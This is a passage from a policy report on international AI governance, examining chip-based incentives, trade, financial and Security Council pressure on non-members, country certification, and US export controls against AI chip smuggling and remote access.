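China has a rival offer, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement to found it, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The Standard counted 37 members by November.

Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) reported in August that the United States planned to exclude countries that joined both camps. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα διεκδικούν συμμάχους στην κούρσα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), the source was an undated draft letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement, and the letter described membership of Pax Silica as a commitment. By October the State Department was saying publicly that a trusted partner could not take a substantive part in a competing initiative.

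Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO three weeks later, and in November it was still in both groups. The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) reports that the country has a data-centre deal involving Nvidia worth up to $10 billion and received a record $2.8 billion of Chinese investment in 2025. Singapore is a founding signatory of Pax Silica, and its government told parliament in September that it was considering an invitation to WAICO (CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026)).

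Washington has some reason to worry that a member of both groups could pass on restricted technology. It could address this by attaching conditions to the technology itself, as the Gulf licences do. A general ban on joining the other group would harm safety, because a state with good relations on both sides could pass on incident reports or host inspections that neither power would accept from the other. The ban would also make American chips a reward for loyalty, and a government that had stayed out of the other group to get them might reasonably ask why it should accept safety rules too.

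### Whether the reward lasts

Belfield argues that chips give states a lasting reason to stay in a regime because they go out of date within a few years, so a state that wants to stay competitive has to keep buying. This is true of a state that wants to lead. If it received 100,000 H100s and then left the regime, and its rivals doubled their stocks every year, its computing power relative to theirs would fall to an eighth of its initial level in three years, even if no chip failed.

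But the state could start a 10²⁶ FLOP run on the day it left and finish in about a month. Better algorithms would more than make up for chips that failed. At the rates assumed earlier for a holdout, the chips still working after three years could do about 110 times as much as the original stock could at the start, measured by the models they could train. The true figure would probably be lower, because the state would have to keep learning new methods from abroad. The threat of losing future chips therefore works much better on a government that wants a competitive AI industry than on one that wants a single dangerous capability.

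Members could deliver the chips gradually, for example 5,000 every three months. A state that left after the first delivery would need about 19 months for the same run. One that left after two years would have 40,000 chips and need only ten weeks. Gradual delivery gives inspectors time to check a state's declaration before it has many chips, but the protection weakens with every shipment.

O'Keefe also warns that a badly designed benefit could let a state leave with the shared assets. Some rewards are much safer than others in this respect:

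| Reward | What the state keeps if it leaves | What members can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chips it owns | The chips | Future deliveries, spare parts and support |
| Model weights | The model, permanently | Future versions |
| Rented chips in a member's data centre | Any models and data it has copied out | All use, within hours |
| A model on the developer's servers | Past answers, which it may have used for distillation | All use, within hours |
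| Training and money | Skills and whatever it has received | Future payments |

Until inspectors have checked a new member's declaration, the best rewards are rented computing and access to hosted models. Chips that the member owns could come later. Publishing or handing over the weights of a dangerous model would be a poor reward at any stage.

A threat to withdraw technology is weak if the buyer already owns it or can go to another seller. Nuclear suppliers learned both lessons from India. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation after India's 1974 test, but India kept the Canadian reactor and ran it until 2010. The United States stopped supplying the fuel it had promised for a power station at Tarapur, and France took over in 1982. Buyers of the most advanced chips have few other sellers to turn to, but they can easily get Chinese AI models. The Korea Times reports that Humain, which buys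 American chips, launched a platform in September built on an open Chinese model.

A state that joins a regime to gain access to technology takes a risk if the supplier can easily withdraw it. In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to disable two models. A government that had accepted inspections in return for those models would have lost them through no fault of its own. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told The Korea Times that access for countries such as Britain and Germany depends on the "whims" of Washington and Beijing. States should concede less for access the more often a supplier cuts it off for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

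A regime could reduce this risk by allowing suspension only for breaches that inspectors had confirmed. O'Keefe suggests formal procedures to restrain the most powerful members. The IAEA keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for states that meet their safeguards obligations but lose their supply for political reasons. An AI regime could reserve some computing capacity in several countries for members whose supplier cut them off unfairly. This reserve would need to be large enough for public services, but not for a frontier training run.

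### Fairness to states that did not write the rules

Many governments would have little say in such a regime. Deasey-Weinstein complains that countries like the Cayman Islands must follow rules they "had no hand in writing" and that require institutions they do not have. She wants proper funding for training and a cheaper way to meet the same standard, such as giving AI duties to an existing financial regulator. The EU set aside about €1 billion to carry out its AI Act and still fell behind, so her doubts about copying the EU's approach are reasonable.

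A country that joins to get technology may also object, on grounds of sovereignty, to foreign control over part of its territory. In May 2026 the head of a Philippine development agency said that the United States had asked for a planned Pax Silica industrial zone to operate under American law and that the Philippines had refused. Helberg denied asking for diplomatic immunity and said the aim was legal certainty for investors.

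Poorer states also have an alternative in China, which has given grants or loans for projects that use AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to figures from the research group AidData reported in The Korea Times. China can make such offers without requiring recipients to accept safety inspections. O'Keefe expected this competition and proposed that recipients help design the package from the start, including the benefits they would receive.

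That would improve the offer, but it would not answer the complaint made about the NPT since 1968, that the strongest states exempt themselves. A regime that denies chips to a country for having no frontier regulator would be hard to defend while its leading member had no federal frontier law. The duties should also match what a state can do. A country with only light duties, such as reporting incidents, could in return receive money for the staff to do this work and cheap access to models. Those benefits would cost little compared with a data centre, and they would be of almost no use for training a dangerous model if the country later left.

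## Trade, financial and legal pressure on non-members

Some governments will refuse inspections even when offered chips or money in return. Members can then try to make staying out harder by restricting trade with these countries, publishing warnings that make foreign banks wary of them, or asking the UN Security Council to impose duties on every country. Treaty law restricts these methods less than it first appears to.

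### What a treaty can do to an outsider

Under Article 34 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state that has not consented. Article 35 binds an outsider to a duty only if the members intended this and the outsider accepts in writing. Rights are easier to grant, because Article 36 presumes that an outsider accepts them unless it indicates otherwise. The members of an AI treaty could therefore promise incident warnings to every country but could not order a non-member to admit inspectors. A legal commentary, *Article 34 General rule regarding third States*, bases the rule on the sovereignty and independence of states but notes that the rule is not absolute.

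Under Article 38, a treaty rule can still become binding on outsiders as custom if states generally follow it and regard it as law. The United States, for example, has never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea but treats most of its rules on navigation as customary law. Custom is an unreliable way to bind outsiders to AI rules. In 1969 the International Court of Justice refused to hold West Germany to a rule for dividing the seabed from a treaty it had signed but not ratified. The court accepted that custom can form quickly, but it required nearly uniform practice, including by the states whose interests the rule specially affects. For limits on frontier training, those states would include the United States and China, so other countries could not create a custom without them.

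Members of an AI regime cannot order a non-member to test its models, but they can agree not to buy from it, as long as they respect their other treaties, such as those on trade. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if it was obtained through a threat or use of force that violates the UN Charter. The article does not mention economic pressure. Developing countries tried to add it when governments negotiated the convention, but they got only a separate declaration condemning it. A state that joined an AI regime to escape a trade ban could call the ban unfair, but would struggle to argue that its membership was invalid.

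### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members to cut back chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Under *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. The original 1987 text, also published by UNEP, had banned such exports only by developing-country members, but the ban was later extended to all members. Members also stopped importing certain products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and aerosol cans, from non-members.

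Under the ozone treaty, a non-member could keep trading if it submitted data and the members agreed that it was fully complying with the controls. The penalty therefore applied only to non-members that failed to control ozone-depleting chemicals. An AI regime should copy this exemption, which would help places such as Taiwan that may be unable to join. Taiwan could not join the ozone treaty either, but it followed the phase-out, partly to protect its exports.

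By September 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the Montreal Protocol. How much the trade rules contributed is hard to tell, because other reasons to join appeared at about the same time. In June 1990 members set up a fund to help developing countries switch to other chemicals. It started with $160 million for three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. Both had held out for money. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, stood to lose more from the trade ban than it could gain from the fund, and also joined in 1992.

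Joining also became cheaper. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would phase them out. Manufacturers soon found substitutes for most uses, and some companies saved money by switching. The trade ban probably persuaded exporters, while aid mattered more to large developing countries, but every country made its choice with more than one of these influences in place. Most of the important traders also joined before the ban could do them much harm, so trade figures cannot show how much each influence mattered.

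A trade ban without these advantages has done less well. The Basel Convention, which took effect in 1992, prohibits trade in hazardous waste with non-members unless a separate agreement covers it. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, and still trades waste under separate agreements. *Non-party trade provisions in multilateral environmental agreements* recommends that negotiators of a plastics treaty consider banning all imports of covered plastics from non-members. A complete ban would put more pressure on holdouts but would also cost members more.

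### Chemicals that could become weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade more narrowly, according to how dangerous each chemical is. Members may not transfer nerve agents or other chemicals with few peaceful uses to non-members. Since April 2000, the treaty has also banned trade with non-members in a second group of chemicals, mostly weapons ingredients that industry uses in modest amounts. Members may still export common industrial chemicals that can serve as weapons ingredients, such as phosgene, if the buyer's government certifies that the use is peaceful.

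The prospect of these restrictions influenced the United States. Its chemical industry warned that staying out could cost up to $600 million a year in exports, and the Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, five days before it took effect. But the restrictions have not persuaded Egypt, Israel or North Korea to join. Egypt links its membership to Israel's nuclear weapons. A government that believes its survival depends on advanced AI would probably stay out despite lost sales, as Egypt has.

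### Climate clubs

Members can penalise outsiders much more heavily by putting a tariff on everything they sell. The economist William Nordhaus tested this for climate policy in 2015, using a model that divided the world into 15 regions. Members of a "climate club" adopted a minimum carbon price and charged a uniform tariff on all goods from non-members, regardless of the emissions from making them. Without a tariff, no club survived. With a target carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in every region, but with a target of $100, even a 10% tariff, the highest he tried, was not.

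The tariffs worked so well partly because they did little harm to the members. A country with a large market can gain from a small tariff, since foreign sellers lower their prices to keep customers there. This avoids a problem in the earlier ten-state example, where punishing outsiders could harm members more than the coalition benefited them. But Nordhaus assumed that non-members would not retaliate, and proposed changing trade law to forbid retaliation.

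This assumption is much less plausible for AI. In April 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145%. China responded with 125% tariffs and restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need. In May the two governments suspended most of the new tariffs. The dispute was not about AI safety, so it is only a rough guide, but it is hard to believe that a 5% tariff would make China accept limits on frontier training.

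A tariff would hurt smaller states more, though perhaps not enough to make them comply. Suppose that a state sells goods worth 10% of its national income to the club's members. If its exporters absorbed the whole of a 5% tariff, the state would lose about 0.5% of its income a year. It would readily accept that loss if it expected to gain more from an unrestricted AI industry. Nordhaus's results for a $100 carbon price likewise suggest that a demanding rule needs a much larger penalty than a modest one. Tariffs might persuade a state to report incidents and protect model weights, but probably not to give up a frontier programme.

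### Financial blacklists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) pressures non-members without restricting trade itself. The G7 governments founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it now has about 40 members. Most other countries have promised, through regional bodies, to follow its standards. The FATF publishes lists of countries with serious gaps in their laws or enforcement. The "grey list" names countries that have agreed to fix the gaps. For countries on the "blacklist", the FATF can call on governments to restrict financial dealings, but it has done so only against Iran and North Korea.

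The political scientist Julia Morse argues that the FATF's grey list works because of how banks respond to it. Regulators fine banks that fail to check their customers. Standard Chartered, for example, paid $1.1 billion for breaches of money-laundering rules and sanctions. Banks need a quick way to judge which customers are risky, and the list is easy to add to their calculations. They may then delay payments from a listed country, charge more for them or close accounts. Banks in that country lose business and press their government to meet the FATF's standards.

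Morse found that almost all countries listed by the FATF adopted a strong law against terrorist financing within 60 months, compared with about 25% of unlisted countries. Germany and Brazil, which were unlisted, acted more slowly than some listed countries. The difference is large, though it probably exaggerates the role of financial pressure, because the FATF also tells listed countries exactly what to fix.

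Researchers disagree more about the financial damage. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Morse's earlier paper, found a large fall in money from foreign banks. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020) point out in *FATF blacklists don’t work the way you think they do* that missing data had reduced Morse's sample to 10 of 47 listed countries. When they included all 47, the effect disappeared. Two later papers found losses, though of very different sizes: *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), for the IMF, and *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), for the Inter-American Development Bank.

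| Study | Evidence | Effect of listing |
|---|---|---|
| *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* | 10 listed countries, 2010–2015 | Bank inflows fall by 15–16% |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance | 47 listed countries, 2010–2015 | No significant effect |
| Kida and Paetzold | 89 mostly emerging and developing countries, 2000–2017 | Capital inflows fall by 7.6% of GDP |
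| Lagarda and Verastegui | Bank, capital and currency flows around listing dates | Inflows fall by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

Kida and Paetzold also measure flows against quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, their estimate means a loss of $1.9 billion a quarter, while Lagarda and Verastegui's means $325 million to $650 million. The lower figures probably better reflect the list's own effect, because Lagarda and Verastegui looked for a sudden change when the FATF published its decision. They are therefore less likely to blame the list for weaknesses that were already driving investors away, but their method misses money that left earlier, while the FATF was still evaluating the country. Case-Ruchala and Nance's result is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had to drop the controls for other economic influences to keep all 47 countries.

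A government may also comply because its ministers and bankers expect a loss, even if investors would hardly react. This would explain why a list with modest measured effects has changed so many laws. A new AI list would not start with a reputation for causing losses, and it would need someone to do what banks do for the existing list. Companies would have little reason to pay attention to it unless they had a duty to act, so members could require cloud companies, investors and insurers to run extra checks on AI developers in listed countries, and fine those that did not.

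An AI regime could not wait 60 months for results, since a well-funded entrant may catch up in about 15. It would also need governments to enforce their new laws. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, report that 76% of countries complied with the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but acknowledge that nobody can easily measure whether money laundering fell. A government could similarly copy a model AI law and get off a list of non-compliant countries without ever inspecting anyone.

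Listing can also hurt people who had nothing to do with the offence. Some banks avoid whole countries because checking each customer costs too much, and Morse says that for a time no foreign bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru. The damage can outlast the listing. Lagarda and Verastegui found that inflows recovered only 40–70% of their losses after a country left the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

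Politics affects which countries the FATF lists and how others see those decisions. Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022. In 2021 India's foreign minister said his government's efforts had kept Pakistan there, which supported Pakistan's complaint that its rival was using the FATF against it. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist it, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. An AI list would raise the same suspicion if American officials could add one of China's partner countries for buying Huawei chips.

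### Duties from the Security Council

The UN Security Council can impose a duty on every UN member at once, because states agree to carry out its decisions when they join. On 28 April 2004 it used this power in Resolution 1540, seven months after President George W. Bush proposed such a measure. The resolution forbids states to help terrorists and other non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires every state to pass and enforce laws against this, secure dangerous materials, and control its borders and exports.

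Implementation has been much slower than adoption. A committee of the Council collects reports and matches states that need help with those that offer it, but it cannot punish anyone. By its 2022 review, all but a few UN members had reported at least once. Many still lacked important laws or the means to enforce them, especially for securing biological materials and controlling exports. Some poorer governments did not make the controlled goods and had more urgent problems than writing export controls for them. The Council has extended the committee's mandate to 2032.

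Some states also objected to the method. Pakistan, then a Council member, voted for the resolution but argued that 15 governments should not make laws for the rest of the world. The five permanent members could agree fairly easily because the resolution did not touch their own weapons. Trager and colleagues note that their interests diverge more over AI than over nuclear technology. Each also has a veto and would use it to block unwanted restrictions on its own frontier developers.

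A narrower AI resolution is more plausible. It could require every state to outlaw the use of AI to build biological weapons, make companies protect the weights of the most dangerous models, and report thefts. The United States opposes any new global body to govern AI, but this resolution would not need one. It would do little about projects run by a government or by a company with that government's permission. Resolution 1540 covers only people and organisations acting without a state's lawful authority.

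### Certifying whole countries

Trager and colleagues combine several of these methods in their proposal for an International AI Organization, which would certify countries instead of companies. To earn a certificate, a country would have to adopt minimum safety standards and show that its regulator could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips, models and other AI products to them.

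A country could lose its own certificate if it did not apply these restrictions. This addresses a common weakness of sanctions, that each government would rather others bore the cost. Members would enforce the rules by default, and a government that wanted to trade with an uncertified country would have to persuade the other members to change the rules. But the arrangement depends on a few large markets. Trager and colleagues warn that if one left, others might follow or fall back on weaker rules.

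The standards would apply to new companies too. Trager and colleagues suggest, as one possibility, that each country license models above 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not rent chips to an unlicensed developer. The two figures are consistent, since 1,000 H100s would take about a month to perform 10²⁴ operations at the speed assumed earlier, but they would soon need revising. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that proposed thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and that their proponents expected to revise them as algorithms improved.

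National regulators would do most of the inspections, which would keep developers' secrets from foreign officials. A small jurisdiction such as the Cayman Islands could ask the organisation to inspect companies on its behalf, and so qualify without building a complete AI regulator. In 2023 Trager and colleagues hoped that governments could agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a summit, but several summits have since taken place and the organisation does not exist.

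Aviation is good evidence that certifying countries can work. The US Federal Aviation Administration rates foreign regulators, not individual airlines, against international safety standards. In January 2014 it lowered India's rating, which stopped Indian airlines from adding flights to the United States. India hired more inspectors and regained the higher rating in April 2015. Mexico lost the higher rating in May 2021 and regained it in September 2023. Both governments wanted access to a large market and knew what they had to fix. This kind of pressure may be harder to apply to AI, because officials can stop an aircraft at an airport but an AI service reaches its users over the internet.

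### Stopping AI at the border

The import ban on AI services in MIRI's plan would be hard to enforce, because countries can block a service only partially. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores. People who had already installed the app could often still use it, and others could download the model's weights elsewhere online.

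Governments can block payments to an online service more easily than they can police its users. In 2006 the United States required banks and card companies to stop payments to illegal online gambling sites. PartyGaming, a leading operator listed on the London Stock Exchange, left the American market within weeks. PokerStars, a private company, continued to accept American players until prosecutors seized its web address in 2011. A similar AI ban would therefore work best on a company that wants respectable investors and large corporate customers. Members could forbid their businesses to buy an uncertified service and their cloud companies to host it.

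Such a ban would do much less against a developer that gives its model away, because it earns nothing from downloads. Members could still keep an uncertified open model out of banks and hospitals, but this would also hurt their own start-ups. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and a start-up that has built its product on one would have to replace it, perhaps with a more expensive model. A secret government project with no customers would lose nothing from the ban.

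The proposal to restrict all goods that rely on uncertified AI is even harder to enforce. The ozone treaty faced a similar problem with products such as circuit boards, which manufacturers had cleaned with CFCs but no longer contained any. In a 1993 decision listed by UNEP, the treaty's members concluded that banning such goods was not feasible. A customs officer also could not tell whether an uncertified model had helped to design a car. Trager and colleagues accept that software is difficult to control and expect export rules to develop further. A regime would do better to begin with AI services and products that contain a model, since sellers can at least declare which model they use.

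A narrow ban would also be easier to defend under trade law. Trager and colleagues argue that World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow restrictions that protect life or essential security, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily. A government may have to show that its measure helps achieve its aim and that no reasonable alternative would restrict trade less. In a 2005 ruling on a dispute between Antigua and the United States over online gambling, the WTO's appeals body accepted that a ban could protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown it treated foreign and domestic betting on horse races alike. An AI ban would have a similar weakness if members exempted their own untested models.

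The United States has no federal law on frontier models, so it would not initially qualify for a certificate under the licensing standards that Trager and colleagues suggest. If the certifying organisation made an exception, China and others would have good reason to treat the certificate as a political favour. If it refused, the coalition would lose the largest AI industry and much of its power over everyone else.

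Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI while giving others a voice. This might persuade the strongest states to take part, but it would also let them judge themselves. Independent assessors should apply published tests to every country, and each country should have a right to appeal and a date for its next review. Countries with no large data centres or frontier developers should not need a certificate. Otherwise the regime would invite the same complaint that Morse describes about the FATF, which expects countries such as Fiji to pass elaborate laws against crimes that may be rare there.

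## Export controls against new firms and intermediaries

Border officials can intercept AI chips but can do little about software. The United States has therefore relied mainly on export controls to put pressure on foreign AI developers. These controls forbid sellers to ship certain goods abroad without a government licence. A control can stop a known buyer on the day it takes effect, but it is much harder to stop a company that was registered last month and that no government has heard of. If a well-funded entrant can catch up in about a year, officials have to find such a company within months.

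### A supply chain that is narrow at one end

AI chip production depends on a few companies. Besides Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, these include SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which supply nearly all of the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and a few American and Japanese makers of chipmaking equipment. Many more companies can resell the finished chips, which pass to server builders, distributors and cloud companies in dozens of countries, and the original seller can soon lose track of them.

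American export law reaches foreign factories through the foreign direct product rule. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the rule can cover a product that never enters the United States if its maker used American designs, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced AI chip meets that condition.

The Commerce Department first restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022, according to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* (2022). Nvidia responded by designing chips for Chinese customers that stayed just within the limits. A year later the department added a second limit, based on a chip's computing power per unit of area. It also extended the controls to any company whose ultimate parent is based in China, wherever the company is located, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export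 Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) describes. The department added controls on fast memory in December 2024.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has since loosened policy in one respect. Officials now consider some exports to China case by case instead of refusing them by default. The change covers Nvidia's H200, but the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain banned.

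### From single letters to whole countries

The US government's quickest tool is a letter from the Commerce Department telling one exporter that it needs a licence for certain goods or buyers. The requirement applies as soon as the letter arrives. Nvidia received one on 26 August 2022 that stopped sales of its best chips to China six weeks before the public rules appeared. The department wrote to TSMC in November 2024, within weeks of news that Huawei hardware contained a processor made by TSMC. TSMC had apparently made it for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that was not on any list of restricted companies at the time. Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS reported in 2025 that Huawei had already obtained more than two million of these processors. A letter also binds only the company that receives it, so the buyer can try another seller.

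A catch-all control covers unlisted goods and buyers, without a government letter, whenever the exporter knows of a forbidden use. The United States adopted its version around the time of the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq had built up its weapons programmes partly with equipment that fell just outside the control lists. In principle the control applies to a new company's first order, but it depends on the seller, who has a commercial reason to believe the customer. American law counts deliberate ignorance as knowledge, and a rule of November 2026 goes further for AI chips. If a foreign data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers, the exporter has to resolve the doubt before shipping, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

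It takes much longer to add a company to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of parties to whom exports need a licence. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is a recent example. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that officials began investigating it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. On 23 November 2026, 18 months after asking for the records, the Commerce Department announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the list. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

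Some of that delay was probably political. Clubic's *Affaire des puces NVIDIA*, citing Reuters, says Washington had added nobody to the list since October 2025 and had put off listing the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT to avoid tension with Beijing. The listing came amid a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive.

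Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that blacklisting Megaspeed would achieve almost nothing because the listing lacked a special designation for foreign-made chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* notes that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced AI chips. The listing still matters because officials will now refuse Megaspeed a licence by default.

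The owners of a listed company can also register another one under a new name. To address this, the Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule extends a listing to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties. The rule adds their stakes together, so it would cover a company owned 30% by one listed firm and 20% by another, according to *BIS's 50% Rule* (The National Law Review, 2026). Control alone doesn't trigger the rule, so a listed firm could avoid it by keeping 49% and choosing the whole board, or by asking a friend to hold the shares.

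The rule was in force for only about six weeks. The department issued it at the end of September 2025 and suspended it for a year from 10 November. The United States agreed to the suspension in exchange for a pause in China's restrictions on rare-earth exports, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes. On 9 November 2026 the department extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, and the rule will return after that unless the department acts again, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). For AI chips, the parent-company test of 2023 already covers many of the same subsidiaries, so the suspension probably leaves a larger gap for other goods. Even so, a tool against evasion is unreliable if a government can trade it away in an unrelated dispute.

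Country-wide rules take a long time to write, but they work fastest against an unknown company because officials don't need to have heard of it. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. The same rule also requires a factory such as TSMC to have a licence to supply certain advanced chips, unless the American government has approved or authorised their designer.

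These rules treat every newcomer as a possible security risk. A Malaysian start-up now needs a licence for chips that an American company can install in Malaysia after filing a monthly report. New Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for automatic authorisation and have to seek individual approval. Officials could make this fairer by deciding on small orders within a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, and by giving local companies the reporting option that American companies have once they have passed an inspection. The American exemption is hard to justify on security grounds alone, since smugglers have also used American companies.

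### Following one order

Suppose a listed Chinese developer wants 5,000 Nvidia chips. It first tries to buy them openly, then through a new company, then through a reseller, and finally rents them.

| Step | Tool that applies | Who has to notice | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer orders in its own name | Entity List | The exporter's screening software | None |
| A new company, 60% owned by the developer, orders | Parent-company test for AI chips; Affiliates Rule when in force | The exporter, by tracing the owners | Days |
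| A reseller in Malaysia orders and ships the chips on to China | Catch-all control; country-wide licence since November 2026 | The exporter or a licensing officer | None if they see through the order; otherwise 18 months or more until a listing |
| A data centre in Thailand rents its existing chips to the developer | Remote-access rule since November 2026 | The data centre, by checking its customers | Up to 90 days for existing rentals |

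The reseller is the weakest point. At the speed assumed earlier for the H100, 5,000 chips would complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about two months. If the reseller stayed in business as long as Megaspeed did after investigators asked for its records, the developer could finish nine such runs before the listing. The new country-wide licence should make this route harder to use, but the reseller could move to a country outside the rule. In one case in Taiwan, the accused allegedly declared Japan as the destination for servers bound for China.

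Renting chips was easier still, because until November the Commerce Department had mostly controlled where a chip went. A customer in Shenzhen could lawfully log in to a data centre in Malaysia, as The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) explains. The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. The limit is fairly strict, since by the earlier arithmetic 750 H100s would need almost 13 months for a 10²⁵ FLOP run. Data centres that already exceed it have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

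The rule counts data centres together if they share a workload, so a developer can't evade it by dividing a training run among several sites. It could still rent small amounts of computing power at unconnected sites for separate experiments. If a customer had a Singaporean address and a hidden Chinese owner, the data centre would also face the same problem that new companies pose for Nvidia, but with fewer lawyers to handle it.

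A court might strike down part of the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department used to say that renting out computing power was not an export. The department had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over such rentals. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law.

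The reseller's own government can often act sooner than the US government. Malaysia learned this from the nuclear smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In October 2003, Western governments intercepted centrifuge parts that a Malaysian factory had made and the network was shipping through Dubai to Libya. The factory said it had not known what the parts were for. Malaysia passed its first comprehensive export control law in 2010, and used it in July 2025 to require permits for re-exporting American AI chips. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Officials can compare the two figures, and should inspect a data centre that has imported 5,000 chips but uses only enough power for 1,000.

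### How many chips get through

Nobody has counted the smuggled AI chips, and estimates differ partly because they measure different things. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. It extrapolates from known cases using a model of two smuggling routes: shell companies that buy small batches, and cloud companies that serve as fronts for large batches.

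Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how many AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The first starts with alleged smuggling cases, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. This unit compares chips by their arithmetic speed, so one newer chip can count as two or more. Epoch assumed that between 10% and 80% of smuggling comes to light, most likely about a quarter, and discounted allegations that might be false or shipments that might never have arrived. This gave a median of 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each might handle, which gave 700,000. Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

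| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm | "Recent years", published November 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts of chips | None given |

The agreement between Epoch's two methods is only partly reassuring, because both rely heavily on the same news reports and court cases. The first method's estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that goes undetected, which is a guess. SemiAnalysis's figure is harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts it to between 1.5 and 2.1 million chips by counting only the chips' own power. If the figure also includes cooling and the rest of the server, as in the earlier example of 50,000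 chips drawing 70 megawatts, it would represent about 1.1 million H100s, well within Epoch's range.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could differences in how the two customs offices classify goods.

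Epoch's central estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing capacity at the end of 2025, with the rest bought legally or made in China. This leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes them and estimates a total of around 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but warns that outsiders cannot know the number with any precision.

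### Prosecutions and the Senate hearing

Criminal cases can punish smugglers and expose their methods, but they usually come after the chips are gone. Hao Global, a Houston company, and its founder pleaded guilty in October 2025 to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. The scheme had begun a year earlier. In October 2026 prosecutors announced the arrest of Earthmade Computer's owner over servers worth more than $300 million that allegedly went to China in 2023 and 2024.

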